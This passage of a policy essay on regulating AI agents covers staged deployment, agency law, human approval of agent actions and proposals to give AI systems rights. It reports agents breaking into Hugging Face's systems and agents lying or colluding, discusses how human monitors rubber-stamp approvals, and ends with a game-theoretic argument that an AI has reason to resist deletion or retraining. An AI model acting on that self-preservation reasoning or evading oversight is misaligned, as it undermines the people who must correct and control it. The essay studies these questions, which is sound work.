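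Supporters of staged deployment can point out that the DMV withdrew only the kind of driving that had gone wrong, and did so before a serious accident. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. But a safety record averaged over 270 million miles of mostly ordinary driving is a poor guide to how the cars behave around unusual roadworks. Finding a fault can also be easier than fixing it, as the failure of the steps taken in May shows.

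### What a trial is worth

In the first example about shopping agents, settling the rule now cost 20 on average and waiting cost 35. Suppose a trial costs 4 (T), including any harm to participants, and lowers the chance of choosing a wrong rule from 0.5 (p) to 0.2 (q). A wrong rule still costs 40 (E). The expected cost is then:

T + qE = 4 + (0.2 × 40) = 12

The trial beats both alternatives. But it may also create customers, jobs and lobbyists that make the practice harder to undo. If that entrenchment adds another 10, the total is 22 and settling first is again the better choice. A trial is better than settling at once if the losses from the trial itself, including entrenchment, are less than (p − q)E, which is 12 here. Even a trial with small losses isn't worth running if it teaches very little. If it lowers the chance of a wrong rule only to 0.42, the total is 20.8.

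These figures assume that agents don't spread outside the trial while it runs. That is reasonable for prescriptions in Utah, which normally need a human prescriber, and for driverless cars in California, which need a permit. Shopping agents need no such permission, so they could spread during a trial. If that spread brought on a quarter of the cost of waiting, the total would rise from 12 to almost 21, and settling the rules first would be slightly better. Trials therefore work best where an existing rule prevents deployment outside the trial, which means the case for staged deployment partly depends on some rules being settled beforehand.

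### Reversal, consent and scale

Utah's pilots are easy to reverse in law because the office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason, but they may become harder to reverse in practice. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts", and the company has talked to regulators in Arizona. A few hundred acne patients could go back to a doctor fairly easily, but if the service spreads, clinics across several states might reduce the staff who handle renewals. A fixed end date helps because people who want a pilot to continue must then make the case for it.

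Consent is a harder problem. Unlike Nolla's patients, who sign up for the service, the road workers near Burlingame never agreed to the driverless cars. Hugging Face didn't agree to take part either when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Those models were unreleased, so even the stage before deployment affected outsiders.

One reply to the objection about consent is that pedestrians don't individually consent to learner drivers either. Legislators set the terms, and drivers carry insurance. Similarly, Utah's legislature authorised the sandbox, the state publishes the agreements, and companies must carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves. A licensed physician's name goes on each prescription, and injured patients can still sue. This is a good answer for Utah, but not for trials where a company sets its own terms.

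Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, objects that doctors must qualify before they treat patients alone. He wants national licensing standards for medical AI, with its risks measured before deployment, and complains that companies now define their own benchmarks. Utah replies that a company may propose benchmarks but the state must approve them. But medical training also has stages, in which junior doctors treat real patients under supervision. Bressman doubts that exams are a useful test of AI, since a model can do well on them and still behave unpredictably in a clinic. His doubt strengthens the argument for some supervised practice before a licence.

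A trial with a few agents may also be a poor guide to a society with many. A trial of a hundred acne patients is a reasonable guide to the next thousand, because one person's cream rarely affects another person's skin. Clindamycin, an antibiotic on Nolla's list, is an exception, because heavy use of antibiotics across a population breeds resistant bacteria, an effect that such a small trial couldn't detect.

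Agents in markets affect one another much more. A single agent that waits for a hotel to cut its prices may find a bargain, while a hotel that expects a million such agents may never cut them. Agents that share a model can also make the same mistake together, as the three cars in one construction closure suggest. A regulator can raise the number of agents gradually and watch for changes at each step. Experiments with simulated markets can also help. A gradual increase would catch an effect that grows with the number of agents, but it might miss one that appears suddenly, like a flash crash.

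### Who can stop a trial

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The board said it had learned of the project only after it went live. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, that the board's role is advisory, and that the Office of AI Policy can cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks. The office and the board later formed a joint working group.

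The state had a reasonable case for continuing the trial while physicians checked everything. But the office that approved the trial also decides whether it has gone well, and it may be slow to stop the trial because it was set up partly to foster innovation. Federal regulators could also have authority over the system. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration.

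OpenAI has made some of these decisions about its systems. By its own account, it paused a large training run in 2026 and restarted it on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place. In November it brought in assessors from four outside organisations, including METR, to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes. Outside assessors make it harder for a company to overlook bad results, but the power to inspect a system doesn't include the power to stop it. California's DMV has both powers over Waymo, which can't return to the state's freeways until it shows that its fixes work.

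OpenAI has also asked for binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls on Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements based on what a model can do. Such a law could let an outside authority make the final decision on whether a developer moves to the next stage.

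## The case for relying on existing law and correcting later

Even if a government passes no law about AI agents, contract, negligence, fraud and consumer protection rules already bind the people and companies that use them. Some scholars and policy writers would rely on those rules, let courts and regulators deal with harms as they appear, and legislate only for gaps that real cases expose. This works best if agents spread slowly enough for courts to hear the early disputes before many more arise.

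### Slow adoption and unpredictable effects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large changes, but only after companies turn new abilities into products, people learn to use them, and organisations rearrange their work. Electric power barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their factories around production lines.

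Figures on AI use can obscure the same lag. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect even slower adoption where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in testing partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. When hospitals used it, it missed two-thirds of cases.

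If they are right that adoption will be slow, waiting has smaller drawbacks than supporters of early rules suppose. In the earlier calculation about shopping agents, slow adoption lowers both the harm that builds up before a rule takes effect (H) and the cost of undoing the habits formed by then (K).

Waiting may also produce better rules, because a technology's social effects are harder to predict than its abilities. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor cite the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. His 2021 predictions about AI's abilities by 2026 proved very accurate, but his predictions about its effects on society mostly got the direction wrong. AI companions surprised most observers, while the election manipulation many people expected had not materialised.

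They therefore want governments to invest in resilience, meaning preparations that limit damage whatever causes it. Examples include mandatory accident reports, protection for whistleblowers and better cyberdefences for hospitals. Their 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, describes how early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage. Faster patching, safer browsers and rewards for reporting bugs addressed the problem without restricting access to computers.

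They admit that the US government has neglected resilience, which requires many agencies to work together. This is a difficulty for people who want to correct problems later, since a government too disorganised to prepare for problems may also fail to correct them.

### How the 2025 forecasts have fared

As of late 2026, the forecast of slow adoption has held up in most of the economy but failed in software. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor rejected the idea that people were adopting AI at unprecedented speed. Nine months later, in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), they called adoption among software engineers "exceptionally rapid". By September 2026, Narayanan was writing that many teams were using AI to write nearly all their code.

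Their claim that economic effects lag behind use has held up better. In a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 per cent more software releases. People still had to decide what to build and check that it worked. Employment of American software engineers is still growing, though Federal Reserve economists estimate that it is growing about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. So far AI seems to have slowed hiring without causing mass layoffs.

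Elsewhere the answer depends on what people count. Stanford's AI Index found that 88 per cent of organisations used AI in 2025, according to International Business Times' *AI's Next Infrastructure Question* (2026). But an organisation that uses AI may use it only a little, and shopping agents still place very few orders. The journalist Derek Thompson challenged Narayanan and Kapoor on safety in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) but agreed with them about jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor had also predicted that 2027 would look much like 2025, which still seems more likely for shops and clinics than for software firms.

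The most important claim for the law is Narayanan and Kapoor's, from April 2025, that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in tasks where mistakes have serious consequences, even without regulation. That is still true of medicine but no longer of AI research. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80 per cent of the code the company merged, as Salvaggio (2026) recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Criminals can also adopt AI quickly because, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept, an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company first.

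Caution isn't automatic, even for ordinary products. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025 after an untested update. X withdrew it briefly, and millions of people then went back to asking it for facts. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that checking a fact is very different from prescribing a drug. But they also credit part of medicine's caution to regulation, such as the Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices, so slow adoption is a poor reason to do without such rules.

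### Who is bound when an agent signs a contract

Suppose a café owner uses an AI agent to buy supplies and tells it to spend no more than $2,000 on any order. The agent signs a $30,000 contract with a coffee roaster for a year's supply of beans. The owner doesn't want the contract, but the roaster insists on enforcing it.

Agency law, the rules on when one party can bind another, has dealt with human versions of this dispute for centuries. An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes its principal wants, based on the principal's words or conduct. It has apparent authority when the principal's words or conduct lead the other side to reasonably believe that the agent may act for the principal. The café is bound if either exists, so the result depends on the facts of each case.

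| What happened | Is the café bound? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The owner had also told the agent to lock in a year of beans at the best price, whatever the limit. | Yes | The agent had actual authority. |
| She had set the limit privately, but had paid this roaster for three earlier orders above it. | Probably | Her payments gave the agent apparent authority. |
| The roaster had never dealt with the café and took the agent's word for it. | Probably not | An agent can't create authority by claiming to have it. |
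| She learned of the contract and kept accepting deliveries under it. | Yes | She ratified the contract, which means she approved it afterwards. |

These rules fit AI imperfectly. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, because only a person can be a legal agent. A court might apply the rules by analogy, looking at the owner's instructions and settings in place of an agent's beliefs. Or it might treat the AI's signature as the owner's own, which could bind her more often.

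A person can't escape a contract her AI system made just because no human read it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by every US state except New York, two programs can form a contract without anyone reviewing it.

The roaster does lose one remedy when the agent is software. A human agent who exceeds his authority can owe the roaster damages, but software has no money to pay them, so the loss must fall on the café, the roaster or perhaps the company that supplied the agent. Roasters therefore have a reason to ask for proof of authority before they sign, and they could start doing so without any new law.

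### Air Canada and AB 316

Courts have already decided whether a company can deny responsibility for its software. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at full price and claim the discount within 90 days. But the answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

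Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument in February 2024. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and couldn't expect customers to check one page against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

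The ruling applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation and required no AI statute. It doesn't bind other courts, though, and the case was easier because the chatbot only gave information and its operator's name was on the website.

California has since barred a similar argument by statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue in court that the AI did so autonomously. The law creates no new liability, and defendants can still dispute causation, argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, or blame someone else.

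The hard cases will be about foreseeability. In California, the user in Hadfield and Koh's handbag example couldn't blame her agent, but she could argue that she didn't foresee the sales. A court would then have to decide how much supervision a reasonable person gives an agent.

AB 316 is itself an early rule, but an unusually safe one, because if California repealed it, courts would go back to deciding the point themselves, and few people would have built a business around it.

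### Innovation without prior permission

The policy analyst Adam Thierer makes a broader case for waiting in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show that serious harm is likely. In his view, rules written to prevent the worst outcomes also prevent the best ones, and nobody can identify the products that were never made as a result. He prefers to fix problems as they arise, through courts, insurance, competition and public pressure.

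Supporters of this view criticise early rules partly for targeting imagined harms. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software for fear of helping criminals, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Encryption later made online banking possible. Narayanan and Kapoor, who give this example, also worry that early rules set categories too soon. A law that labels all insurance work "high-risk", for example, would treat an agent that decides claims the same as one that reads scanned forms.

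Early rules can also protect large companies, because compliance has fixed costs. A $1 million legal bill is trivial for a company with $10 billion in revenue but ruinous for a start-up with $2 million. In *The EU AI Act is Coming to America* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy writer who has worked on AI in the Trump administration, made a similar complaint about a wave of state bills.

Critics add that bad rules are hard to repeal. The encryption restrictions are weaker support for this, since court rulings and executive action eventually rolled them back. But companies and users had to fight for that change, and people who would benefit from a product that doesn't exist yet seldom lobby for it.

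Thierer has proposed a "learning period moratorium", during which states would hold off on regulating AI. Tech Policy Press' *House Moratorium on State AI Laws Is Overbroad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional* traces a ten-year freeze on state AI laws to that idea. The House of Representatives passed a version of the freeze in May 2025, but Congress later dropped it, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Shorter freezes have remained popular. In June 2026, one House member from each party proposed overriding state laws on model development for three years, according to Peremptory's *Congress's AI Bill Wants to Freeze State Laws for Three Years*.

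### Ball's draft statute

Ball (2025) proposes a narrower federal law, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. For three years, it would bar states from imposing new duties on how developers build, train, test or release models in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, and enforce general laws on fraud, contracts and civil rights. The ban would expire automatically. It would probably not affect AB 316, because that law bars a legal defence and doesn't regulate how developers build models.

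Ball would also clarify the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. When someone sues over harm from AI, the court should consider how the developer distributed the model and whether anyone had "material control", meaning both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct or change the system in the situation that caused the harm. In the café dispute, a company that ran the agent on its own servers and could have enforced the $2,000 limit would probably have had material control. A developer that had published the underlying model for anyone to download probably wouldn't have. Neither finding would settle the case, since the draft creates no presumption for or against liability.

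Some duties would start during the freeze, generally within about six months, and outlast it. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on advanced AI research over three years would have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. If children might use their models, developers with 25 million monthly users would have to publish how they intend those models to behave. These thresholds spare start-ups, which shows that an early rule doesn't have to favour incumbents.

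In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Be It Enacted*, Ball argues that many questions about AI don't need answers yet. Waiting helps only if people learn in the meantime. The disclosures he proposes would give the public more information about the largest developers, but his proposed freeze on state rules would stop states from trying different rules for developers and comparing the results.

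### Where existing law runs out

Existing law can do little when nobody can find the principal. If the agent that ordered the beans had used a false name and a rented server, the roaster would have had no one to sue. AB 316 removes a defence, but that doesn't help a plaintiff who can't identify a defendant. Narayanan and Kapoor would protect the targets of attacks directly, just as spam filters and browser warnings stop fraudulent e-mails whoever sent them. Such protections prevent some losses but don't compensate victims for the rest, so closing this gap probably requires a new rule on identifying agents.

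Harm spread over many victims is also difficult to correct, because each may lose too little to justify suing. A faulty billing agent could add $3 to a million bills, costing customers $3 million in total. Moffatt's dispute over a few hundred dollars took 15 months. Customers can sometimes sue as a group, though American companies often use arbitration clauses to prevent it. Public enforcers are the best answer, and Ball's draft would preserve states' power to enforce consumer protection law.

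But enforcers have to notice the problem first. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media's harms have been very hard to attribute and that regulators acted slowly. They also accept that they should have applied resilience more clearly to diffuse risks. Ball's freeze could make this worse for pricing, where there is already evidence that algorithms keep prices high. Under it, a state could penalise a shop for using such an algorithm but couldn't make the developer test for the problem before release. A review in the legal journal Jotwell observes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws against harms that AI already causes, so their view leaves room for a rule requiring such tests.

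Courts may also be too slow. The tasks that leading models can finish have been doubling in length about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow about 18-fold in the 15 months between Moffatt's conversation and the ruling in his case, and an appeal in a larger case could take years. Supporters reply that the duty to take reasonable care doesn't need rewriting for each new model, and that the speed at which people adopt agents is what matters to courts. This is persuasive for café contracts, but less so for a new practice that thousands of firms adopt before the first judgment.

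Self-improving AI would be the hardest case for the argument. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before. It attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI's help with coding, though with substantial uncertainty, as Salvaggio reports. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan defends his framework "unless and until" something such as self-improvement makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He doubts that self-improvement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

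Even so, in September he suggested that fully closed-loop self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI without people involved, would be a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a developer uses. A rule against this would have to be in place before it happened, because afterward people might no longer understand the research well enough to correct it.

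## The case for not releasing fully self-directed systems

Most questions about living with AI agents arise because the agents can act without a person's approval. If a person approved every important step, a victim would know whom to sue, and legislators wouldn't have to decide whether an agent may own property or has any claim to keep running. Some researchers conclude that companies shouldn't create fully self-directed systems, and the demand that a human control every company rests on similar reasoning. Supervised AI would still raise some of these questions; for example, a tool that lets one accountant do the work of three affects jobs even if she approves every step.

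### Why risk rises with the control people give up

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank systems on five levels by how much of a program's operation the AI model controls. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into the following year.

| Level | What the model controls | At the complaints desk |
|---|---|---|
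| Simple processor | Only its own text | It drafts a reply for staff to send. |
| Router | Which fixed path the program takes | It sends a message to refunds or to repairs. |
| Tool call | Which available tool to use, and with what details | It picks the refund tool and fills in the amount. |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and when to stop | It looks up the order, pays the refund, e-mails the customer and checks whether anything remains to do. |
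| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | It writes a program that cancels the shipment in the supplier's system, and runs it. |

They oppose only the last level, which they define as a system that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints".

To reach that position, they collected descriptions of agents from research, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and picked out 14 values that agents affect. They judged how the risk to each value changes as autonomy increases. They concluded that the risk rises for nine values: accuracy, consistency, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, safety, security, trust and truthfulness. They found that more autonomy could bring both benefits and risks for the other five: assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability.

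One reason not to release fully self-directed systems is that errors can do more harm as a system gains autonomy. A simple processor that misreads a complaint produces a bad draft, while a multi-step agent may refund the wrong customer and then act on that mistake in the next five steps. The main objection to the last level of autonomy, where the agent writes its own code, is security. At the first four levels, the developer decides what code the agent can use, so she can stop it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may create a vulnerability she didn't anticipate.

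This careful list of what could go wrong includes no estimate of how often each harm happens or how much damage it does. Mitchell and her co-authors also find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, which seems to conflict with their own finding that agents become more helpful with each level of autonomy. Coding agents now routinely write and run new code, so the objection depends heavily on what counts as a predefined constraint.

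The historical example is more persuasive. In 1980, American computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before staff compared separate warning systems and found the mistake. People were useful because they had a second source of information and the authority to stop the response.

### An AI that predicts but doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio wants to build powerful AI that has no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that dangerous agency requires intelligence, an ability to affect the world, and a preference for some outcomes over others. A chess program prefers winning to losing, but a program trained only to forecast rain accurately has no preference between rain and sunshine. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no preferences, and it could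 only estimate probabilities.

It would have two parts. A world model would propose theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Each theory would count in proportion to how well it fits the data and how simple it is:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

P(theory) is a theory's probability before seeing the data, and it falls exponentially as the theory gets longer. The system would average over all the plausible theories instead of choosing the best one.

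That matters when a Scientist AI works as a guardrail, checking what another company's agent proposes to do. Suppose an office agent wants to delete a folder. There is a 90 per cent chance that the folder holds duplicates, in which case the risk of serious harm is 1 per cent. There is a 10 per cent chance that it holds the only copies, in which case the risk is 80 per cent. These figures are invented, but they give an overall risk of:

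(0.9 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.089

A guardrail with a 5 per cent risk limit would block the deletion, but a system that relied on the most likely theory would estimate the risk at 1 per cent and allow it.

Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build this, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* A year later, his team published a formal safety argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). They would label most text as something a person claimed, so that the system explains human statements instead of imitating them. Training would never reward the system for what happens after someone uses its answers. Under the paper's assumptions, this training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated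 way across many questions to cause serious harm. Such patterns are rare, and the training would not favour them.

The proof covers only hidden goals inside the predictor, not misuse, honest mistakes or agents that someone builds on top of it. The labelling step has requirements but no finished algorithm yet, and the experiments to test the assumptions are only proposals in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). According to a critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, the design is likely to run into the same failures as agents. Governments can fund this research, but they can't yet require companies to use the result.

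Bengio thinks the work is urgent because he hypothesizes, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, that ordinary training methods led to the agent break-ins of 2026. Models first learn to imitate text by people pursuing goals, and developers then reward them for completing tasks and pleasing raters. If he is right, the incidents will probably get worse as models improve, unless developers change how they train them.

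### AI that advises and AI that acts

The economist Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, objects to autonomous agents even if they do exactly what their owners want. *Two Models for Agentic AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) contrasts an AI that advises a person with an autonomous AI that decides for her. He worries that autonomous agents would automate more jobs and deprive people of the experience of making their own choices. In the version published in Gulf Times, his most original argument is about bargaining.

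Suppose a part is worth $100 to a buyer and costs a supplier $60 to make. Two people might settle on $80. A buyer whose agent will never pay more than $61 could take almost all of the $40 gain if the supplier has no other customer. But if the supplier then gets an agent that won't accept less than $99, there is no sale and both companies lose. Acemoglu compares this to a game of chicken between two drivers who never swerve.

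An owner could tell an agent to hold firm in a negotiation, as companies already tell human negotiators to do, or just as easily tell it to split the difference. A threat never to compromise works only if the other side believes that nobody will overrule the agent. A rule that a person must be able to overrule the agent would make the threat less credible, which is a good reason to require human approval even when the agent is perfectly reliable.

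### One task done both ways

This position would still permit many systems, including advisers, guardrails and agents that stop for approval before important steps. Mitchell and her co-authors would keep some human control even over artificial general intelligence. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) takes the milder view that full autonomy is premature and that systems combining people and agents should come first.

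The cost of approval depends on the task. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents took 88.3 per cent less time than people on tasks that both completed. With one model, a task cost $2.39 on average, 90.4 per cent less than human labour, which implies that a person would cost about $25. A bookkeeper on $25 an hour might need an hour to match a batch of invoices to a bank statement and pay the ones that are due. If she needs 15 minutes to check an agent's work, the options compare as follows at those rates.

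| Method | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The bookkeeper does everything. | 60 minutes | $25.00 |
| The agent prepares the payments, and she checks and approves them. | 22 minutes | $8.64 |
| The agent matches the invoices and pays them itself. | 7 minutes | $2.39 |

Requiring approval keeps about 72 per cent of the savings. If a typical mistake costs $2,000, her $6.25 of checking per batch is worthwhile as long as it prevents at least one mistake in every 320 batches. But a payments company with 1,000 batches a day would need 250 hours of checking a day, and would have a strong reason to stop checking.

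Checking can also take much longer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study of tasks that take experts seven hours on average, found that AI could save time and money even when an expert reviewed the output and redid bad work. But experts grading the results took more than an hour for each comparison.

### Approval without reading

The bookkeeper's 15 minutes are wasted if she clicks "approve" without looking. The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which used to ask permission for individual commands by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of these requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers caught it, while an automated check blocked 89 per cent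 of the same commands. The share of testers who caught it fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 requests.

The human reviewers caught only six commands that the automated check missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. Anthropic sells the product, and real users may be somewhat more careful than the testers, who weren't protecting their own projects. But these caveats can't fully account for the gap, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on step-by-step approval.

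Mitchell and Ghosh have since accepted much of this criticism. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that supervising agents wears down the attention and skill it requires. If developers then train new models on tired users' approvals, the models may learn to produce plans that are easy to skim. The paper recommends asking for approval only at consequential steps, grouping related actions for review, giving reviewers breaks, and planting errors to see whether reviewers notice.

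Anthropic's figures suggest that better-designed approval can work. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude showed them before starting, compared with 3 per cent of its individual requests for approval. Some of those rejections were probably matters of taste, but people were at least reading the plans. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The case for human control is much stronger for plans and irreversible actions than for every step.

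### Systems that can't wait

A driverless car on a freeway travels about 29 metres a second. If a remote supervisor took two seconds to approve each turn of the wheel, the car would travel almost 60 metres before responding. A rule requiring approval for every action would ban driverless cars, including Waymo's, whatever their safety record.

Neither proposal needs to go that far. A driverless car doesn't write itself new abilities on the road, so it needn't count as fully autonomous on Mitchell's scale. Bengio and colleagues accept that people might safely operate narrow agents, whose knowledge and actions are limited to one field, and give driving as an example. In practice, this is staged deployment with a fixed boundary, where a regulator can approve the kind of driving in advance and withdraw permission later, as California did with freeways.

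An agent with a narrow purpose can still be unsafe. Bengio's team warns that narrow systems could collude, and the pricing programs that learned to keep prices high did nothing except set prices. Regulators would have to consider what many copies of an agent do together as well as what one can do alone.

### Where a tool becomes an agent

A Scientist AI could become an agent with very little extra work. Someone could write a program that queries it for what an agent would do next to reach a goal, carries out that action, feeds back the result and repeats. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this. LawZero is now researching agentic extensions of its predictor, so even the leading advocates of non-agentic AI expect people to want systems that act.

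Supporters can reply that the law often draws lines across a continuum, as speed limits do. They can also propose regulating the software around the model instead of the model itself. An inspector can check whether that software lets the model spend money, send messages or delete files without approval, which is easier than telling whether the model has goals. Because the rule depends on inspection, it is easier to enforce against a bank or a hospital than against a hobbyist who runs an open model at home.

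### Competition and bans that have held

Companies and countries that hold back may lose to those that don't. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2025), compares a simulated economy that uses AI only as a tool with one where agents can replace workers and researchers. The agent economy grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, and by 2045 it was about 3.6 times as large. A steady gap of 3.8 points would make it only about twice as large, so a few extreme simulations probably account for much of the difference. The model also assumes that developers have solved the safety problems, which is the point in dispute. Its results are best read as an upper limit on the growth lost through restraint, but even a fraction of that loss would tempt a government to abandon restraint.

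Bengio and his co-authors agree that competition pushes developers towards more autonomy, and see global coordination as the only way to escape that pressure. BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he called for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls. Such controls may be harder to enforce for AI, because nuclear inspectors can look for reactors and enriched uranium, whereas removing an approval step may take one change in a settings file. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already start with permission checks switched off.

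Some bans on other technologies have held. Countries agreed in 1995 to prohibit laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army relied on them, and no army has made them a standard weapon since. Many countries forbid cloning a human being, and there is no confirmed case of it. Other restrictions were broken or did not last. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons but secretly ran a huge programme. The precautions that Bengio's team cites, on research that makes viruses more dangerous, included an American funding pause that lasted from 2014 to 2017.

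A ban on all agents would probably fail because almost any company could save money with one, whereas blinding lasers and human clones have few customers. A ban on only the last step to full autonomy has a better chance, because companies could keep most of the savings on tasks like the bookkeeper's and would have less to gain from cheating. That ban would be hardest to enforce in high-volume work such as payments, where companies would spend the most on checking.

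## The case for giving AI systems rights and duties of their own

A ban on fully self-directed systems could fail, leaving people to deal with a capable AI that has aims of its own. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting such an AI make contracts, own property and sue. They want these rights mainly to protect people, by giving the AI more to gain from trade than from conflict. Their argument doesn't depend on whether the AI can feel anything, though a separate, moral argument for rights does.

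### Why both sides would attack

The law now treats an AI system as the property of the company that made it. If a system shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals and a replacement would share 80 per cent, the owner has a strong reason to delete or retrain the old one. A system that could plan well enough would expect this and have a reason to prevent it. It would also expect police and courts to help the owner, so disabling the owner alone wouldn't protect it.

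Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game with illustrative payoffs. The players are humans and an AI of roughly human ability, and each can attack or ignore the other. Shutting the AI down or retraining it counts as an attack, and so does anything the AI does to stop people pursuing their goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
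| **The AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans ignore the AI, it gets 3,000 by ignoring them and 5,000 by attacking. If humans attack, it gets nothing by ignoring them and 1,000 by fighting back. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and humans face the same payoffs. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, an outcome where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects deletion.

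The result depends on the order of the payoffs, and Salib and Goldstein accept that the order could be different. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to escape. They also think today's models are too weak for such a contest, since people can still switch them off.

### Why a promise not to delete is fragile

The obvious remedy is to promise the AI that nobody will delete it. Suppose the promise moves 1,500 from humans to the AI when it obeys, leaving the AI with 1,500 and humans with 3,500. The AI now does better by obeying than by rebelling, and humans do better by putting it to work than by leaving it alone.

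But the peace fails if the numbers change slightly. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the AI still needs more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile. That leaves humans with less than 2,999, so they would rather leave the AI alone, in which case it does best by attacking. Humans may also break the promise later, because everything they give the AI comes out of their own share.

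### How trade changes the game

Trade can make both sides better off. Suppose an AI offers to invent a vaccine in return for computing time. In the paper's numbers, each side has 1 before the exchange and 3 after it. Without courts, a side that takes what it was promised and gives nothing back gets 5, while the other gets 0. Each expects the other to cheat, so they don't trade and both stay at 1. If the victim can sue, damages and legal costs leave each side with 2 after a breach, so both keep the bargain and end up with 3.

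For this to work, the AI must own what it earns, or its developer could take back the computing time it was paid. It must also be able to sue anyone who damages it, or people could force it to work by threatening it.

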